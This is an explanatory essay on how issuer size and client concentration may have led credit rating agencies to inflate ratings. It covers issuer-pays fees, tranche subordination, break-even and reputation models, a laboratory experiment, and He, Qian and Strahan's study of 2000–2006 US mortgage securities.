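# Issuer size and client concentration as levers over credit rating agencies

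## How rating agencies are paid and what a large client can threaten

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. They give letter grades to government bonds, company bonds and securities backed by mortgages or other loans. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the best, through AA, A, BBB and lower grades to D, for debt already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as investment grade, and those below as speculative, or "junk". S&P estimates the probability that the lender will suffer some loss, while Moody's and Fitch also take into account how large the loss would be.

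The issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt, usually pays for the rating. An issuer that sells many securities is a valuable client, and it can take its fees to another agency if it dislikes its ratings. Since the 2008 financial crisis, economists have tried to determine whether agencies gave such clients better ratings than they gave smaller clients for the same risk.

Issuers need ratings because many investors cannot, or are not allowed to, buy debt without them. A large bank or insurer can study a borrower itself, but a small institution or private investor seldom has the staff to do so. Regulation adds to the demand. According to *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013), federal regulators in 1936 restricted US banks to bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as investment grade. The regulators of insurers and pension funds later wrote ratings into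 their own rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) for agencies whose ratings would count for such purposes.

Private contracts have a similar effect. SEC staff (2025) observed in an annual report on the agencies that many fund managers and pension plans have guidelines naming the agencies whose ratings they require, and that some bond indices admit only bonds rated by particular agencies. Index funds then buy the bonds in the index. Insurers also use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against an investment, so a better rating on the same bond lets them hold less capital.

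### From the investor's fee to the issuer's

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroads that he sold to investors. His early competitors charged investors too. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, agencies began to charge issuers instead and gave the ratings to the public for free. White remarks that nobody has thoroughly explored why, but offers two likely reasons: photocopiers had made manuals cheap to share, which threatened sales, and issuers had good reason to pay for ratings because banks and insurers wanted rated bonds.

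People saw the conflict of interest in this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, from the start. In 1968 the *New York Times* reported that an S&P vice-president, Brenton Harries, had denied that fees from issuers might create one. White describes the danger as an issuer threatening to take its business to another agency unless it gets the grade it wants. Agencies could in turn threaten to publish an unfavourable rating that the issuer had not requested.

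Charging investors also creates conflicts of interest. A large subscriber may want an upgrade for a bond it owns, or a low rating on new bonds so that it can buy them at higher yields. SEC staff list both risks, but they describe issuer-pays as the agencies' main business model, and its conflict is that an agency may rate too generously to keep a client.

White finds no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving way to pressure from an issuer, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness. This record is evidence against the idea that the issuer-pays model is enough by itself to corrupt ratings. But it predates the agencies' heavy involvement in mortgage securities, where a handful of issuers brought them deal after deal.

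### What the issuer can hold back

Much of the client's leverage comes from the timing of the fee. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, cite the SEC's account of 2008, in which an agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a break-up fee for analysis already done. An issuer that disliked a proposed rating could therefore drop the agency late in the process and leave it with little or no pay for its work.

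The issuer had several chances to learn the likely grade before the agency published it. The US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes the steps for mortgage securities. The investment bank that arranged the deal sent the agency data on each loan and a proposed structure. An analyst ran the loans through a statistical model to estimate losses, compared the result with the structure, and discussed it with the bank. A committee inside the agency then voted on the grades. The bank could accept them or appeal, and the agency published them once the issuer had accepted. The process usually took several weeks. In documents the subcommittee obtained, analysts and bankers negotiated over how the details of a deal would affect the grades of its parts.

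Without threatening anyone, an issuer can exploit this process by asking several agencies for preliminary opinions and hiring those that offer the highest ratings. *Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) points out that this practice, known as rating shopping, inflates the ratings investors see even if every agency honestly reports what it finds. In a rating favour, by contrast, the agency gives one client a better grade than it would give another for the same credit risk. A small issuer can shop around but has only one fee to withhold, while a large one can also make the agency worry about losing next year's deals. Agencies reply that they have a reputation to protect, but how far that restrains them depends on market conditions.

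### Tranches and the value of a AAA

A rating agency can favour the issuer of an ordinary company bond only by giving the bond a higher rating. With mortgage-backed securities (MBS), it can favour the issuer in a way that is harder to spot.

An MBS pays its investors out of the repayments on a pool of mortgages. The issuer divides the deal into tranches that take losses in a set order. He and colleagues give the example of a $100 million deal with $80 million in a AAA tranche, $10 million in a BBB tranche and $10 million in a B tranche. If homeowners default, the B holders bear the first $10 million of losses and the BBB holders bear the next $10 million. The AAA holders lose nothing until losses pass $20 million.

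Subordination is the share of the deal that absorbs losses before a given tranche does. Here it is 20% for the AAA tranche, 10% for the BBB and 0% for the B. The study by He and colleagues uses a reversed scale. Its "Level of Subordination" is the share of the deal with the same rating as the tranche or a better one, which gives 80%, 90% and 100%, so a higher number means less protection.

Buyers accept a lower interest rate on a AAA tranche because they regard it as nearly safe, and the issuer keeps what it saves in interest. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the AAA tranche pays 0.3 percentage points above a benchmark rate and the BBB tranche pays 1.5. If the agency lets the issuer move $5 million from BBB to AAA, the issuer saves 1.2% of $5 million, or $60,000 a year, for as long as the securities are outstanding. Moving 5% of a $1 billion deal, or $50 million, would save $600,000 a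 year. A bigger AAA tranche is also easier to sell, because only about 1% of corporate bonds are rated AAA and many pension funds and banks wanted top-rated securities that paid more than those bonds did.

The mortgages are the same as before, so the buyers now carry more risk. The cushion under the AAA tranche has shrunk from 20% to 15%. If the pool loses $18 million, the AAA holders lose $3 million that the BBB holders would have borne under the old structure. The BBB tranche is now only $5 million thick, so a $15 million loss in the pool wipes out its holders. Under the old structure, the same loss would have cost them half their money.

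An analyst can give way to a client by accepting a slightly thinner cushion, without calling a bad bond a good one. The right thickness depends on a forecast of defaults, which reasonable people could dispute. The Senate subcommittee illustrates the calculation with a pool of riskier loans in which 30% of the income goes to protect a AAA portion of 70%. Actual cushions were often much thinner. In the 5,548 deals from 2000 to 2006 for which He and colleagues had the figures, AAA tranches made up 89% of the value on average and 94% in the median deal, which left a median cushion of about 6%. Some deals had further support not counted in these percentages, such as an unrated bottom tranche.

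### Three measures of a client's importance

Researchers and regulators have gauged the importance of a client in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

Market share, which He and colleagues calculate from the previous year's deals, is the fraction of all deals that one issuer sells. Revenue share is the fraction of an agency's income that comes from one client. A US rule bars an agency from rating a client that provides a tenth or more of its income. Shared business, which Efing and Hau use, is the volume of an issuer's securities that a particular agency rates over a period. The same issuer can give much more of this business to one agency than to another. From 1999 to 2011, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same.

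A hypothetical case shows how much the measures can differ. An issuer sells $10 billion of securities in a $100 billion market. Each deal is rated by one agency, which the issuer pays 0.04% of the deal's value. A large agency with yearly revenue of $2 billion rates $8 billion of the securities, and a small agency with yearly revenue of $10 million rates the other $2 billion.

| | Large agency | Small agency |
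|---|---|---|
| Issuer's market share | 10% | 10% |
| Shared business | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Fees from this issuer | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Share of the agency's revenue | 0.16% | 8% |

The large agency does four times as much business with the client, yet the small one depends on it fifty times as heavily.

An issuer's market share is the same for every agency, so it cannot explain why two agencies would treat that issuer differently. Shared business might explain the difference, and it also varies more over time, which is partly why Efing and Hau prefer it. Its weakness is that an issuer may send more work to an agency because it already likes that agency's ratings. Revenue share comes closest to measuring what the whole agency would lose if the client left, though it can understate the pressure on a manager whose own unit depends on a few large clients.

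### Few clients and a great deal of money

According to He and colleagues, the ten largest issuers of mortgage-backed securities (MBS) sold 55% to 68% of all deals each year from 2000 to 2006, excluding securities from government-backed bodies such as Fannie Mae. General Motors, which had a lending arm, was the largest issuer until 2003, and the mortgage lender Countrywide was the largest from 2004. The top ten's share peaked in 2001 and had fallen to 59% by 2006, so rising concentration cannot explain anything specific to the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

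The volume of business grew. Subprime mortgage lending, which goes to borrowers with weak credit, rose from $65 billion in the late 1990s to over $600 billion in 2006. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006. At the peak, it drew 44% of its revenue from rating structured finance (securities built from pools of loans) and 32% from corporate bonds. In a statement that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published in April 2010, Senator Carl Levin said the yearly revenue of the three big agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and attributed most of the increase to complex instruments.

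An estimate for Moody's suggests that an issuer could be among the most important in the market and still supply well under a tenth of a big agency's revenue. If the ten biggest issuers had paid 60% of Moody's structured-finance fees, roughly in line with their share of mortgage deals, together they would have supplied about 26% of its revenue, or less than 3% each on average. The estimate is rough because structured finance included much besides mortgages and the leading issuers would have paid more than the average.

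Frequent clients could get lower fees. In a 2008 fee schedule, S&P quoted companies a rate of up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500, and said it would consider other arrangements for those that issued in large volume. It is natural to expect the same for issuers of mortgage-backed securities, according to He and colleagues, though their direct evidence concerns corporate bonds. Such discounts show that S&P was willing to bargain with big clients over money, but not that it gave them better ratings. If anything, a discount slightly weakens a client's leverage, since an issuer that pays less per deal has less revenue to take away.

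It is much harder to find out whether the agencies also gave large issuers more lenient grades. A large issuer may own better mortgages than a small one and so deserve its higher grades. Or it may put worse loans into its deals because it expects lenient treatment, in which case comparing AAA slices will understate the favour. Counting top grades is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have had to look for ways to test whether large clients got better grades for the same risk.

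## When it pays a rater with few customers to give in

A rating agency that refuses to give a client a better grade may lose that client's fees, but if it agrees and is later exposed, it may lose investors' trust and face lawsuits and fines. Its choice depends on which expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is larger.

Suppose a rating agency has revenue of $100 million a year. If it refuses to give a client the grade the client wants, there is a 50% chance that the client leaves for three years. If it publishes a false grade, there is a 5% chance that outsiders discover it, which would cost the agency $200 million. The expected cost of a false grade is therefore $10 million, whoever the client is.

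The expected cost of refusing depends on the client. One that brings 10% of revenue pays $30 million over three years, and a 0.5 chance of losing that puts $15 million at risk. This is more than $10 million, so the agency gains by giving in. A client that brings 1% puts only $1.5 million at risk, and the agency does better to refuse. The two losses are equal for a client with about 6.7% of revenue. In general:

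Break-even share = (chance of exposure × cost of exposure) ÷ (chance of leaving × years lost × yearly revenue)

The example treats lost revenue as the agency's loss, which overstates it because an agency that loses a client also saves the cost of the work. The example also includes only one favour. If the agency grants one a year for three years, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 14%. The expected cost then rises to roughly $28.5 million and the break-even share to 19%.

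### Why rare failures weaken discipline

A false AAA is usually exposed only when the security gets into trouble, and in good times most weak securities still pay. The table shows how the break-even share rises and falls with the chance of exposure when the other figures in the example stay the same.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of a false grade | Break-even share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
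| 1% | $2 million | 1.3% |
| 2% | $4 million | 2.7% |
| 5% | $10 million | 6.7% |
| 10% | $20 million | 13.3% |
| 20% | $40 million | 26.7% |

If nobody could ever check a rating, the break-even share would be zero, and the rater would profit from giving in to any client who might leave.

The ten largest mortgage issuers each supplied less than 3% of Moody's revenue on average, by the rough estimate given earlier. With the example's figures, a client supplying 3% of revenue would get its false grade only if the agency put the chance of exposure below 2.25%, which is plausible in a housing boom. Efing and Hau expected agencies to give in more readily in booms, when defaults are rare and fee income is high. If the revenue of the agency in the example doubled and exposure still cost $200 million, the break-even share would halve to 3.3%, though a bigger agency would probably also have more to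 lose from a scandal.

Analysts may care even less than their agency does about being found out. *Believe only what you see*, a paper on ratings of bonds and structured securities, quotes analysts' messages from a 2008 SEC report. One analyst, who worried that a rating missed half of a deal's risk, wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Another hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the market collapsed.

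Economists disagree about how much an agency loses when investors discover that it has inflated ratings. Cole and Cooley (2014) argue in *Rating Agencies* that a good reputation is valuable enough to keep ratings sound, and they dispute the common view that ratings lost their worth because issuers began to pay for them. In the example, this would require the loss from exposure to be large compared with the business any client could take away. The loss may not always be that large. Efing and Hau cite theoretical work in which reputation fails to restrain agencies because many investors take ratings on trust, or because investors benefit from inflated ratings under capital rules.

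Competition may make a rater more likely to give in. In a model by Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, rivals reduce the future profit from a good reputation but not the immediate gain from lying. Low fees could have a similar effect. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) describes a result by Strausz (2005) that a certifier which gives little weight to the future must charge more to remain credible. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines debt whose interest rate depends on the borrower's performance. It finds more inflation in the ratings of the agencies' most profitable clients, and concludes that recent settlements between the major agencies and the US government did not prevent it.

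### A strict name with investors and a lenient one with issuers

In the example, the client knows the agency might give in. A real issuer has to guess which agency will be lenient, and an agency that wants the issuer's business has to show leniency without alarming investors. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models this as a problem of "double reputation".

The model has an agency, issuers who pay for ratings and investors who rely on them. Frenkel treats ratings as "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and affect the audience only if it believes them. Outsiders do not know which kind of agency they face. *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation* (Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar set-up with two types of agency. A truthful agency always reports what it finds, while a cooperative one calls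 every security good, except perhaps when the relationship is about to end.

Investors see the published grade and, later, whether the security paid. An issuer that repeatedly uses the same agency can learn more about it, if the issuer knows the quality of its own securities better than investors do. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, say Frenkel's approach is distinctive because the issuer builds up private information about the agency.

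An invented example shows how much more an issuer can learn from a grade than investors do. Suppose that one security in ten is weak, that weak ones default one time in five, and that sound ones never default. At first everyone thinks the agency is as likely to be lenient as strict. An issuer brings a security it knows to be weak and gets a good grade, so it now knows that the agency is lenient. The security has a four-in-five chance of being repaid in full, in which case investors see only a good grade and full repayment. A lenient agency would produce that combination for 98% of all securities and a strict one for 90%, so investors' estimate of the chance that the agency is lenient rises only from 50% to about 52%.

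An agency benefits from a reputation for strictness among investors and for leniency among issuers. A good grade lowers an issuer's interest costs only if investors think the agency is strict. But among agencies that investors trust equally, an issuer with a weak security prefers the one that will overlook the weakness. An early false grade therefore signals the agency's leniency in a way that only the issuer can recognise. The issuer then returns to the agency that treated it well, so neither side has to make a threat.

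A false grade shows the issuer that the agency is lenient, which is worth more to the agency when it has few issuers. The issuer will soon return with another deal, and it controls a large part of the agency's future fees. When there are many issuers, the one that received the false grade brings little business and may not return for years, and the others haven't learned that the agency is lenient. To gain the same reputation among all of them, the agency would have to give many false grades, each of which investors might discover. In the break-even example, an agency with equal clients would give in if it had fewer than 15 and refuse if it had more.

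This reasoning assumes that issuers return, that they do not share what they learn with investors, and that the agency cares enough about future fees to risk a false grade now. It also assumes that investors cannot work out from the published record which kind of agency they face. In *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013) model someone who works for two audiences with opposed wishes. If both audiences see everything, the person can settle on a compromise, and concern for reputation improves the outcome. If each audience sees only the actions aimed at it, the person is tempted to please each in turn, and concern for reputation can only do harm. One remedy Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest is to give up one audience's money and serve the other alone.

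Former Moody's executives have described both reputations, one for accuracy and one for being friendly to issuers. Bouvard and Levy quote a former executive vice-president, Thomas McGuire, who called the agency's track record "our bread and butter", and a former senior vice-president, Mark Froeba, who described a deliberate effort to replace a culture of getting the rating right with one that was "business-friendly". According to a US Justice Department complaint that Efing and Hau cite, a 2004 memorandum at S&P gave client relationship managers a role in discussions of rating criteria. This evidence suggests that both agencies cared how issuers saw them, but it does not establish that any particular issuer got a favour.

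Frenkel argues that the model can explain why ratings inflation appeared specifically in mortgage-backed securities and collateralized debt obligations, which are built from pools of other debts. These markets had few issuers, but they were also harder to analyse than the company bond market and grew enormously in a boom, so the inflation there cannot on its own show that the number of issuers caused it.

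### The experiment with students

Keser and colleagues tested whether leniency wins repeat business by pairing 86 participants at the University of Göttingen for 20 rounds, with one in each pair as issuer and the other as rater. In each round the issuer had a product that was equally likely to be good or bad, and decided whether to request a rating before knowing which. The issuer earned 160 points with a good rating, 20 with a bad one and 95 with none. The rater saw the product's quality and earned 100 points for a true rating, but only 10 if the issuer did not request a rating. A false rating reduced the rater's earnings by 10 points in one version of the game and 50 in the other.

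In a single round, the rater only loses points by lying. An issuer who expects the truth earns 90 on average from a rating, less than the 95 it gets without one, so it should never ask. But asking becomes worthwhile if the issuer sees even a one-in-fourteen chance that the rater is the cooperative type. The rater loses 90 points whenever the issuer doesn't ask, far more than either penalty.

With the low penalty, issuers asked for ratings in 79% of rounds, and raters called bad products good 57% of the time. With the high penalty, the figures were 71% and 46%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Issuers who had received a false good rating were more likely to ask again, and false ratings became much rarer in the last round, when raters had no future requests to lose. This suggests that the raters lied to keep the client.

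The experiment is good evidence that leniency can attract repeat business even when every lie is sure to be penalized. It is weaker evidence about concentration, because every rater had one client and there was no comparison with raters who had many. The experiment also used a fixed penalty in place of investors, so there was no audience that could lose faith in the ratings.

### When a client's threat to leave is empty

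With the original figures, giving in to a client that brings in 10% of revenue pays only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the client will leave. Anything that makes leaving less attractive can therefore protect the agency.

Issuers cannot shop around if only one agency exists, but a monopoly does not always protect the agency. The raters in Göttingen had no rivals, yet their clients could go without a rating and still earn 95 points. If an unrated product had earned only 50, issuers would have done better to request even an honest rating than to go without one.

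A client that cannot sell its securities without a rating is in a weak position if only one agency can supply it. If investors will accept a rating from any of three agencies, the client still has to buy one, but it can choose the agency. An agency is less exposed to this pressure when investors insist on its own rating, as funds do when their guidelines name that agency. A rule that requires ratings from any two of the three big agencies gives less protection, because the client can drop the strictest one.

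A rival agency is useful to the client only if it offers a better grade. When two agencies are equally strict, neither has to fear losing the client to the other, but a lenient newcomer could take the client from either. Clients do sometimes leave, as S&P found in commercial mortgage securities.

The effect of a rival also depends on how many ratings a security carries. In Bouvard and Levy's model, competition improves accuracy when sellers can use only one certifier, because they choose the more accurate one. Good sellers choose it to make their quality believable, and bad sellers follow so that buyers will take them for good ones. When sellers can use both certifiers, as is typical for credit ratings, each certifier has more reason to be inaccurate, because too much accuracy overall would drive the bad sellers away.

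An agency can also resist pressure from a client by issuing a rating the client did not request. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2012) find that unfavourable unsolicited ratings let agencies charge more, since issuers fear punishment if they refuse to pay. Such ratings can also improve an agency's reputation with investors by showing that it resists the temptation to inflate. The client can still withdraw its fee, but it gets the low rating anyway. This defence also gives the agency a means of extortion, and it probably works less well for mortgage securities, since the agency needs the bank's data on the loans.

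### Favours that attract other clients

A small client's fee may be too little to justify a false grade, but giving one could still pay if it attracts other clients. In the example, refusing a 1% client puts $1.5 million at risk, which is $8.5 million less than the expected cost of a false grade. Each new client of the same size would bring in $3 million over three years, so three would more than cover the difference.

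Other issuers have to hear that the agency gave in, but investors must not. If talk among issuers doubled the chance of exposure to 10%, the agency would need seven new clients instead of three. A large client avoids this problem because it already knows how the agency treated it and can reward the agency by itself.

An agency can avoid relying on gossip by loosening its standards for everyone. Bouvard and Levy cite the SEC's 2008 examination as consistent with agencies adjusting their models or input data instead of directly changing the resulting grades. A looser model helps every issuer whose deals are rated with it. In Bouvard and Levy's theory, each seller appears only once and pays a fixed fee in advance, so no client can threaten to take away years of business. Yet a certifier with a reputation for great accuracy may become less accurate to attract sellers of poor products.

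The objection is therefore right that leniency does not require a dominant client. But when a looser standard benefits every issuer, none is favoured over the others. Comparing large issuers with small ones, as He and colleagues did for US mortgage securities, can reveal favouritism towards large ones. It would miss a decline in standards that affected both equally, so finding no difference would not prove that the ratings were sound.

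## He, Qian and Strahan on US mortgage securities, 2000–2006

He, Qian and Strahan tested whether large issuers got better ratings for the same risk by comparing the mortgage securities that large and small issuers sold in the United States from 2000 to 2006. They expected Moody's, S&P and Fitch to favour large issuers, especially in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when there was the most new business to win. They looked at the share of each deal that the agencies rated AAA, the yield buyers demanded at issue, and how far prices had fallen by April 2009, after the housing market collapsed.

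The July 2011 working paper gives the full estimates, and its abstract concludes that large issuers received more favourable ratings. In a revision that October, He and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the patterns "suggest that investors priced the risk" of more inflated ratings for large issuers. The cautious wording suits the evidence better, because yields show what buyers feared, not what happened inside the agency. The *Journal of Finance* published the article in 2012.

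### The deals and the measure of size

He and colleagues took their list of deals from a commercial database and collected ratings, yields and prices by hand from Bloomberg. Their sample had more than 85,000 tranches but many gaps. They had the AAA share for 5,548 deals and the yield at issue for 65,895 tranches, about 44,000 of which had enough other information for the regressions. They had price histories up to April 2009 for only 9,299 tranches, because Bloomberg provides them only for the larger deals. About 45% of those tranches had repaid their holders before the crisis. The price evidence therefore comes from a small and atypical part of the market.

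They measured an issuer's size by its market share in the previous year, so a lenient rating could not inflate the measure that same year. Measuring size in dollars gave very similar results. Countrywide and General Motors each had a share of about 10%.

He, Qian and Strahan measure the boom with a variable called HOT, which is each year's share of the total value of securities sold from 2000 to 2006. It rises from 5% in 2000 to 25% in 2006. The regressions include market share multiplied by HOT, so the estimated effect of issuer size can grow with the market. The charts instead class the top tenth of issuers by market share each year as "big" and the rest as small.

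The regressions also control for the year of issue, the issuer's own credit rating, the expected life of the securities and the location of the mortgages, including the share from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices rose most and then fell most. But they do not control for borrowers' credit scores or whether borrowers had documented their income, both of which help predict default.

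### A larger AAA slice

In 2000, just over 96% of the median deal was rated AAA, for large and small issuers alike. That share then fell for both groups, but it fell further for small issuers, and by 2006 the gap was about 10 percentage points. On a $1 billion deal, a gap of that size means a large issuer could sell about $100 million more in AAA securities than a small one.

This number, the most striking in the study, compares medians in a single year and does not account for differences between the loans. Over 2004 to 2006, the medians were 5.5 points apart and the averages only 2.5. With controls, an issuer with 10% of the market had 1.5 to 2 points more AAA financing than a very small one. There is little sign that this advantage grew in the boom once the regression includes the issuer's own credit rating.

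Small issuers might have had smaller AAA slices because they had moved into the riskiest subprime loans. He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, reply that the five largest issuers of 2006 (Countrywide, General Motors' finance arm, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and IndyMac) all failed in the crisis. This reply is weak, since a firm can fail because of its borrowing or the assets it kept, and they give no failure rate for small issuers for comparison. Their regressions are a better answer, though they leave a much smaller gap between large and small issuers to explain.

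Even that smaller gap disappears with issuer fixed effects, which compare each issuer with itself in years when it had more or less of the market. The estimated effect of size is then slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. He, Qian and Strahan object that this control removes much of what they want to measure, because an issuer's size changes little over time. Countrywide, Lehman and General Motors, for example, were among the ten largest issuers in every year. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that size has no effect, but it also means that the AAA evidence depends on comparing different companies, which may differ in more than size.

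This test could miss a favour to a large issuer if that issuer used worse loans. Suppose a strict agency would rate 90% of a pool AAA, and a lenient one adds two percentage points for a large issuer. If a large and a small issuer use the same kind of loans, the large one gets 92% and the small one 90%. Now suppose the large issuer, expecting lenient treatment, fills its deals with poorer loans, for which a strict agency would allow only 88%. The favour raises that to 90%, so both issuers' deals have the same AAA share.

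Some evidence suggests that large issuers used poorer loans. In the boom years, 47% of the mortgages in their securities came from the four states with the most extreme house prices, compared with 45% for small issuers. Their pools were also slightly less geographically diverse, and their securities had slightly longer lives. He and colleagues infer that the loans were probably also riskier in ways they could not observe. However, the visible differences are small, and if large issuers' loans were better in unseen ways, the test would exaggerate how much the agencies favoured them. He and colleagues therefore needed evidence that depended less on knowing the quality of the loans.

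### What buyers charged for the same grade

He, Qian and Strahan found evidence in yields that agencies favoured large issuers. If a rating sums up credit risk, buyers should demand the same yield on two otherwise similar AAA tranches, whoever sells them. A buyer who demands more from a large issuer presumably thinks that its AAA tranche carries more risk than a small issuer's. The extra yield would reflect poor loans as well as too little protection from junior tranches, so it can reveal favourable treatment that doesn't show up in the share of a deal rated AAA. The test depends on buyers being suspicious, because buyers who trusted the agencies completely would have demanded equal yields however inflated the ratings were.

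The test uses the logarithm of the yield spread, so its results can be read roughly as percentages. For AAA tranches, the estimated effect of size is:

Change in log spread = (−1.23 × market share) + (9.8987 × HOT × market share)

For an issuer with 10% of the market in 2006, when HOT was 25%, this gives:

(−1.23 × 0.1) + (9.8987 × 0.25 × 0.1) = −0.123 + 0.247 = 0.124

The issuer's AAA tranches therefore paid a spread about 12% higher than a very small issuer's. He, Qian and Strahan estimate the difference at about 13%, or 19 basis points on the average spread of 147. That average includes lower-rated tranches, which usually pay more, so the difference on a AAA tranche was probably less than 19 basis points.

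The same formula gives the opposite result for 2000, when HOT was 5%, and the large issuer's spread would be about 7% lower. Averaged over all seven years, size had no significant effect on AAA yields. The finding applies to a boom and does not show that buyers generally distrust the ratings of large issuers.

The yield result holds with issuer fixed effects, unlike the result for the AAA share. The calculation becomes (0.38 × 0.1) + (2.623 × 0.25 × 0.1), or about 10%. The evidence is weaker for AAA tranches. With fixed effects, their boom effect is only marginally significant once the regression includes the number of ratings on each tranche, and it is not significant when the regression also lets the effect of the cushion's thickness vary with the market. For tranches rated below AAA, the boom effect remains significant in every version.

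Controlling for the thickness of the cushion hardly changes the extra yield that large issuers paid. He, Qian and Strahan conclude that buyers worried mainly about the quality of the loans. This would also explain why they found so little difference in the AAA shares.

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, tested whether yields at issue predicted later downgrades and defaults among securities with the same rating. They did for tranches rated below AAA, but not for AAA tranches. Adelino suggests that AAA buyers knew less about the loans than buyers of riskier tranches did. If so, the extra yield on a large issuer's AAA tranche is a poor guide to its hidden risk.

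He and colleagues found a closer link with prices. AAA tranches from the boom that had paid higher yields did fall further in price by April 2009. The results may conflict because a price can collapse without a default. There is no such conflict below AAA, and the inference from yields is stronger there. Corporate bond investors seem to have been similarly wary. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) report in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that these investors demand higher yields when the issuer-paid rating is more favorable than one that investors paid for.

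### Prices after the crash

Yields show only that buyers were suspicious, so He and colleagues used later prices to check whether the suspicion was justified. By April 2009, the median boom-year tranche from a large issuer had lost 54% of its price, compared with 37% for one from a small issuer. Among AAA tranches alone, the gap was 15 percentage points, according to their short paper.

The table shows the differences that remain after the basic controls. Each figure compares securities sold in 2006 by an issuer with 10% of the market to those sold by a very small issuer.

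| Tranches and comparison | Yield spread at issue | Price by April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, across issuers | 12% higher | 10 points lower |
| AAA, with issuer fixed effects | 10% higher | 2 points lower, not significant |
| Below AAA, across issuers | 9% higher | 11 points lower |
| Below AAA, with issuer fixed effects | 17% higher | 19 points lower |

Large issuers' AAA tranches fell further than small issuers' did, but an issuer's own AAA tranches did not fall detectably further when its market share was larger. Some lasting difference between the companies could therefore explain the AAA result. Such differences cannot explain the result below AAA, because the estimate there is larger with issuer fixed effects than without them.

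Buyers were suspicious of large issuers, but the extra yield they received gave them little protection. An extra 19 basis points a year over the average life of 5.6 years comes to about 1% of the sum invested, while the extra price fall was about 10%. This does not prove that buyers charged too little, because a 1% premium is fair for a one-in-ten chance of losing 10%. But if yields had fully reflected the risk of buying from a large issuer, size should not have helped to predict the price falls once the regression included yields. He, Qian and Strahan found that size still helped to predict them. For AAA tranches, adding the yield reduced the effect of size from about 9 points to about 6, and below AAA it made little difference.

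### Illiquid markets and failing issuers

A low price in April 2009 did not necessarily mean that a security would fail to repay. Many of these securities seldom traded, and Bloomberg's prices were the midpoints of dealers' quotes. A holder who had to sell in the crisis might have accepted far less than the mortgages were likely to pay.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked payments on private mortgage securities through 2013. AAA securities lost 2.3% of their principal on average, and those issued from 2006 to 2008 lost nearly 5%. These losses are very high for a supposedly safe investment, but much lower than crisis prices implied. They also cite earlier work finding that prices of an index of AAA subprime securities were inconsistent with any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults.

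A general panic would lower all prices, so it could explain the gap only if it lowered the prices of large issuers' securities more. He and colleagues do not test this directly. They control for the size of each tranche, which is related to how easily it trades, but not for trading itself. Illiquidity is an unlikely explanation for the yields at issuance, because the securities of a well-known, frequent issuer should be easier to sell. It is a more plausible explanation for the later prices.

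Part of the extra fall in large issuers' securities may have come from the loss of expected issuer support rather than from ratings that had been too generous about the loans. Buyers of mortgage securities sometimes counted on the issuer to support a troubled deal even though it had no legal duty to do so, and many of the large issuers had collapsed by April 2009. He, Qian and Strahan control for the issuer's credit rating at the time of sale because it affects the value of that support, but Lehman's rating in 2006 could not reflect the effect of its 2008 bankruptcy on its securities.

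Comparing actual losses of principal by issuer size would be a cleaner test. Even without that comparison, price falls are more credible evidence of bad ratings for securities rated below AAA, because losses on those securities were heavy. Ospina and Uhlig found that securities below investment grade lost more than half of their principal. They compared losses with those implied by each grade and concluded that about three-quarters of AAA ratings were justified, but many ratings of A and below were too high.

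### Shopping for ratings and saving capital

Large issuers seem to have shopped around for ratings more than small ones. During the boom, 22% of their tranches carried only one rating, compared with 15% for small issuers. When their tranches had several ratings, the agencies disagreed 14% of the time, compared with 21% for small issuers. Both differences would be expected if large issuers more often discarded the least favourable opinion. Shopping could then explain the results without any favouritism by the agencies.

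Buyers noticed the signs of ratings shopping. Below AAA, spreads were about 7% higher on tranches with one rating than on those with three, and about 10% higher where the agencies disagreed. The effect of issuer size barely changes when He and colleagues control for the number of ratings and any disagreement. This weakens the shopping explanation but does not rule it out, because issuers did not have to disclose which agencies they had approached. A tranche with two matching ratings might have had a worse third opinion that outsiders never saw.

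He, Qian and Strahan later examined rating shopping directly in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (2016). Below AAA, tranches with a single rating lost more than those with several, and their initial yields predicted the losses. Among AAA tranches, 93% had two or three AAA ratings, and the ratings agreed 97% of the time. Dropping all but one agency can therefore explain little of what happened at AAA. The economists suggest that the agencies were catering to investors who could not buy a tranche unless it had more than one AAA rating. The agreement might also reflect pressure from issuers, since an agency that expected to be the only one refusing a AAA had good reason to fear losing the job.

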